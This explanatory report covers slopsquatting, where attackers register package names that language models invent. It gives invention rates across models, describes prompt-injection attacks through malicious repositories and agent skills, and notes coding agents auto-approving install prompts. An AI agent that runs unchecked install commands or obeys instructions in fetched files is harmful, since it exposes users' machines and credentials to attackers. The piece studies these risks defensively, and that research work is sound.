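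In typosquatting, an attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to type it by mistake. In August 2026, somebody published forty npm packages with misspelled names of popular libraries such as `lodash` and `react`, according to Kundu's report for the security company CloudSEK.

Dependency confusion exploits the names of packages that a company keeps in a private registry. If the company's tools also check the public registry, they may fetch a stranger's package with the same name. Alex Birsan, a security researcher, showed in 2021 that this worked against more than 35 large companies. Microsoft (2026) found a new case in May, in which malicious npm packages imitated the internal names of real organisations.

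In slopsquatting, the model generates the wrong package name, so the attacker doesn't need a typing error or a leaked name. Slopsquatting could overlap with attacks that use leaked names if a model had learned a company's internal package names from leaked code, though no such case seems to be publicly known.

Most invented names don't look like misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues compared each of 76,489 invented Python names with the nearest real one, counting the single-character edits between them. Only 13.4% were one or two edits away, while 37.9% were three to five away and 48.6% were six or more. A filter designed to catch typosquatting would miss most of them.

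The names have other sources too. Of the same 76,489 names, 8.7% were real npm packages, so the model had apparently confused Python with JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues had expected deleted packages to explain many of the inventions, but such packages accounted for only 133 names.

### What the 2024 experiment measured

Spracklen and colleagues gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. About half the tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

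The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 cases (19.7%) the package did not exist. On average, open models invented 21.7% of the packages they named, and OpenAI's models invented 5.2%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

The invented mentions contained 205,474 distinct names, so each name came up only about twice on average. A rare name is of little use to an attacker, because hardly anyone will receive it. To see whether names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invention and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Changing the settings to favour the model's most probable words did not reduce inventions. Many of these errors are therefore systematic rather than random.

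The 43% probably overstates how often two programmers would receive the same name, because the prompt was identical each time and people word their requests differently. Different models in this experiment also rarely invented the same name. Of the invented names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

It is also unclear how many of the invented names a programmer would have tried to install. Only 7% of the output contained install commands. The researchers obtained other names by asking the model afterwards which packages the code or the task needed, to imitate a programmer whose program has just failed because of a missing package. This is a realistic question, but not every programmer would ask it.

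The measured rate of invented packages also depends on the choice of questions. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher who had tested some of the same models earlier, found that GPT-4 invented packages 22.2% of the time, while Spracklen and colleagues measured 4.05%.

### Rates in five newer models

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same tasks to five models released in 2025 and early 2026, and collected 199,840 answers. The first three columns of figures show the share of package mentions that named an invented package, and the last shows the share of answers that named at least one.

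| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both languages | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, because it declined or returned no usable code on 31.5% of the tasks.

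These rates are close to those of OpenAI's models in 2024, so the best models had improved little, if at all. The comparison favors the newer models, because Churilov rechecked their apparent inventions against the live registries and removed about a fifth, and nobody has corrected the 2024 figures in the same way. The tasks had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

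The main change is that an open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now does about as well as the closed models. In 2024, open models invented four times as many packages as OpenAI's. Churilov suggests the reason is that companies now train their models in similar ways and on similarly well-chosen text, but he hasn't tested this. Every model now invents packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, whereas in 2024 JavaScript was worse.

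Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so the table doesn't include the best ones now available. It also leaves out the small models that people run on their own machines. In tests by Djire and colleagues, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters named packages 100,896 times, and 48% of those mentions were of packages that don't exist.

### The names that all five models share

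Churilov's five models invented 2,282 distinct package names, and all five produced the same 104 of them. These shared names are under 5% of the total but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. A single malicious package under one of these names could reach users of models from four companies, whereas the 2024 results suggest a huge number of names that each reach very few people.

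Churilov proposes two reasons why different models invent the same name. They may have learned from the same tutorials and forum posts, which often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name used inside a program. They may also apply a naming convention too broadly, as with `@ember/service`, which is real code but not a separate package. In either case, better training at one company would not stop other companies' models from recommending the same wrong name. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

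Slopsquatting and typosquatting are harder to tell apart for these names. Of the 104 names, 54 are one edit away from a real package's name, and those 54 account for more than half of the 2,699 mentions. Somebody who registered one of them might have been targeting human typos. But the resemblance could also be chance, because PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, and 81 of the 104 are within two edits of a real name.

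### How often somebody registers an invented name

By November 2026, about six months after the models produced the 2,282 names, somebody had registered 25 of them (1.1%). One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one said it was a placeholder to reserve the name. Churilov did not inspect the files of the other 22. Some may come from honest developers, because a name that a model is likely to produce may also appeal to a person.

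These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. Taken together, the five models invented about 4.4% of the packages they mentioned, which is 4,400 in every 100,000 mentions. If the registered names come up about as often as the others, then:

if only the one known package is malicious: 4,400 × 1/2,282 ≈ 2 mentions

if the 22 uninspected packages are malicious too: 4,400 × 23/2,282 ≈ 44 mentions

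So between 2 and 44 of every 100,000 package mentions would have pointed to malware. The true risk was probably lower, because this estimate counts mentions rather than installations and assumes the packages were all available throughout. But no technical barrier keeps the risk low. Uploads are free, and Churilov put the model fees for his whole study at about $1,160. If more attackers took an interest, they could quickly register a larger share of the names.

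Churilov also found that the models suggest at least 23 names that attackers had already used for malware. On npm, 13 of them now lead to harmless placeholders, and PyPI has removed the packages behind the other ten. The attackers may have been typosquatting, so this history doesn't show that they got the names from a model.

Churilov was able to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them because he accidentally published his own list. The day after he privately reported his list of shared names to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, he put it in a public repository, where it stayed for six months. He compared these names with similar ones that four of the five models had invented and that he had never published. None of the 87 published names in the comparison had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished names.

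Publishing the list had no detectable effect, but the test could reliably detect only a very large one, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The list may also have had few readers, since people downloaded the archived copy only 20 times. So this result is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe.

### Two names that spread from a model's output

To test what happens when someone registers an invented name, Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under a name that a model had made up. According to DZone, people and programs downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months, and Alibaba copied the faulty install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. The package harmed nobody because it was empty.

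Download counts exaggerate the number of people involved, because automated systems copy and scan every new package. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, measured this effect in a second case, and Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces that case to its source.

In October 2025 somebody added 47 "skills" to a public code repository. A skill is a text file of instructions for an AI agent to follow when doing a particular job. A language model had written these, apparently without human review, and at least two included instructions to run a package called `react-codeshift`, which did not exist. The name looks like a mixture of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

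Other people copied the files, and by the time Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories. His empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package, and 12 more over the next five days. Downloads usually drop to zero when nobody is looking for a package, so Eriksen attributes these 12 to agents following the instructions. He doesn't show which programs made the requests, and a few people may have followed the instructions too.

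Eriksen traced every copy of this name to a single batch of machine-written files, which is good evidence that a model invented it. Nobody was harmed, and the name now leads to a safe placeholder.

The number of copies is weak evidence of how often models invent the name, because people spread a single error by copying files. Training later models to avoid the name would not have removed it from the 237 repositories, but looking it up when somebody first added the files would have prevented the spread.

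### When an agent does the installing

A programmer who copies an install command can check the package first, but an agent that runs commands by itself may not give anyone that chance. The `npx` command in Eriksen's case asks for confirmation before it downloads something new, but he notes that the agent simply agrees, as most people would. Agents also often run on machines that hold passwords and access keys.

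In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a related attack, "HalluSquatting", with GitHub code repositories and skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for agents, instead of packages. A GitHub address includes the repository owner's account name, but users usually give an agent only the project's name, so the model has to supply the owner.

The researchers asked six models, without search tools, for the command to copy each of 15 popular repositories. The models gave a wrong address 0.9% of the time for the five old repositories and 92.4% of the time for the ten created in 2025, probably because most of the new ones were too recent to be in the training data. An attacker could exploit only some of these errors, because many wrong answers named an account that already belonged to somebody. In 27% of the answers about new repositories, the account was free for anyone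 to register.

In one set of tests, the coding agent Cursor CLI got 93.4% of addresses right when it searched the web before copying the repository, and 99.1% wrong when it did not. The agent chose when to search, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but a model can hardly know the owner of a project that is newer than its training data.

Small changes affected whether the agent searched. With the same model and request, a version of Cursor CLI from January 2026 hardly ever searched and got most addresses wrong. A version from April searched 95% of the time and got 5.6% wrong. When the researchers asked the April version to print the command instead of running it, it was wrong 90% of the time. An invention rate measured on the model alone may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from an agent built on it.

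Unlike an ordinary package, a malicious repository can also attack through prompt injection, in which the agent obeys instructions in the files it has fetched and read. Spira and colleagues tried this on six coding assistants, using one repository as the target, and the whole attack worked in 20–65% of attempts. With three assistants that install skills, it worked in 40–100%. The 40% came from a GPT-5.4 model, which sometimes refused. It was the only model that fully read the skill's scripts before running them.

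The researchers measured these success rates on targets they had picked, so the rates don't represent everyday use. They chose new, popular repositories and 14 skills whose names agents were likely to convert wrongly into the marketplace's identifiers. They trace the errors with skills partly to the instructions the assistant receives, so the model's habits are not the only cause.

The researchers recorded models producing the wrong names in this study. According to their ethics statement, they published only harmless copies of the originals, tried the malicious versions on their own machines and later removed everything. Because they didn't publish the malicious versions, the experiment didn't test whether GitHub or ClawHub would have caught them.

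### Malicious packages that only look invented

Criminals have published many malicious packages that reports link to slopsquatting, but it is much less clear that the packages' names came from models. To show that a name did, someone would have to find it in a model's output from before the package appeared, or at least show that models produce it without having seen the package.

In October 2025 Koi Security found 126 malicious npm packages that were stealing developers' passwords and access keys, and named the campaign PhantomRaven. People and programs had downloaded the packages more than 86,000 times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that the attackers chose names to exploit model hallucinations. The download count doesn't show how many users found the packages through a model.

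The evidence is weaker still for a larger campaign in August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes more than 700 packages that appeared within 48 hours, and the site was soon tracking 788. They posed as tools for mobile apps. When a program loaded one, the package downloaded more malware onto Windows, Mac or Linux machines, so blocking installation scripts, a common precaution, would not have been enough.

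The title uses the term "slopsquatting", but the text says only that the names "appear" to be either slopsquatting or randomly generated misspellings. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* suggests a simpler origin. Many of the names combine a few recurring words, such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later"), with other terms, as a program might. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026) calls the method typosquatting. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the campaign may have grown out of an earlier one that used dependency confusion, possibly aimed at Russian financial firms.

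The four accounts give three different explanations of the names, and none shows that a model produced any of them. The malware was dangerous enough that Sonatype advises anyone affected to treat the whole machine as compromised, but these reports name no victims. The campaign is good evidence that attackers can publish hundreds of packages in two days, but it isn't evidence that they choose names by asking models.

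### How registries and companies respond

PyPI keeps a list of names that nobody may register, and it treats some variants of a name as the same name, such as those with a hyphen instead of an underscore. Churilov sent PyPI's security team his earlier list of more than 100 PyPI names, and the team replied that these rules left 41 of them open to registration. PyPI was therefore already blocking most of the names on his list, though he doesn't know which.

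The placeholders npm leaves after removing malware stop anyone else from taking those package names. npm also lets organisations own a prefix such as `@ember/`, which outsiders can't publish under. Socket reviewed 18 npm names on Churilov's list and found that outsiders could register 12 of them.

Registering a placeholder under an invented package name protects users, but a simple registry lookup will then wrongly count the name as real. If the registry prohibits the name instead, the same lookup finds no package and still identifies the name as invented. Prohibition is therefore better for anyone who trains or filters a model against the registry.

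Registries can't block every name a model might invent. The 2024 experiment alone produced over 200,000, and some of them would be good names for legitimate projects. Blocking the most common ones is more practical. If PyPI and npm blocked all 104 shared names, they would cover 42% of the mentions of invented packages in Churilov's data.

Removing malicious packages is slow. Sonatype reports that the attackers in the August campaign used many accounts with random-looking names and published only a few packages from each, so npm could not end the campaign by closing one account.

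Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms reserve names that models are likely to invent, or stop different owners from using the same repository name. The second idea would be hard to apply on GitHub, where people routinely copy a project into their own account and keep its name. GitHub told the researchers that "creating repositories under available names is expected behavior" and that the risk lies with the models and agents.

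Several of the other companies also treated the problem as outside their reward programmes for security reports. Anthropic and OpenAI said their programmes don't cover what models write, and Cursor said its programme doesn't cover prompt injection. Companies may still fix problems that these programmes exclude, and Google passed the report to a product team. But the exclusions leave it unclear who is responsible when a model supplies the wrong name, an agent fetches the package and a platform hosts it.

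ClawHub gave the most concrete answer. It agreed that invented identifiers are a risk and said it was considering reserving the riskiest ones. It added that registering a name isn't enough for an attack, because ClawHub scans uploads. Spira and colleagues reply that other researchers have found simple ways around such scans, and that one study found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

### Measured and potential harm

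In the cases where a model demonstrably produced the name, reported by Lanyado, Eriksen, and Spira and colleagues, nobody was harmed because researchers got to the names before attackers did. The campaigns that spread malware have no proven connection to model output. The closest to a confirmed attack is the one malicious package among Churilov's 25, but it is unknown whether anybody installed it or whether the attacker got the name from a model.

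These are few documented cases compared with the more than 2,000 court decisions on Charlotin's list. But an invented court case usually wastes somebody's time and costs a few thousand dollars, whereas one malicious package can expose every password on a machine and spread through other software. The harm from malicious packages is also harder to trace. A judge who can't find a case says so in a public ruling, while a company that finds malware on a laptop may never learn whether the employee mistyped the package name, copied it from a web page or got it from a chatbot.

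The absence of confirmed victims is therefore only moderate evidence that attacks are rare. The low registration rate is better evidence because it doesn't depend on victims coming forward. But it covers only six months and five models, and agents that install software without asking are becoming more common.

The opening for attackers depends on how often a model repeats the same invented names, not only on its overall rate of invention, which Spracklen and colleagues treat as the measure. A model that invents 1% of its package names but repeats the same few to thousands of users may be more dangerous than one that invents 5% but produces each name only once, which gives an attacker very little to work with. The danger also depends on whether the repeated names are available to register and whether an agent checks packages before installing them. Halving the overall rate by removing only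 rare names would barely reduce the risk.

The registries hold the best evidence on how many people are exposed, because their servers receive the requests for packages that don't exist. Those records could show which invented names people and agents try to install, and how often. Publishing the full records would give attackers a list of names to register, but a registry could publish only totals, or quietly block the invented names requested most often.
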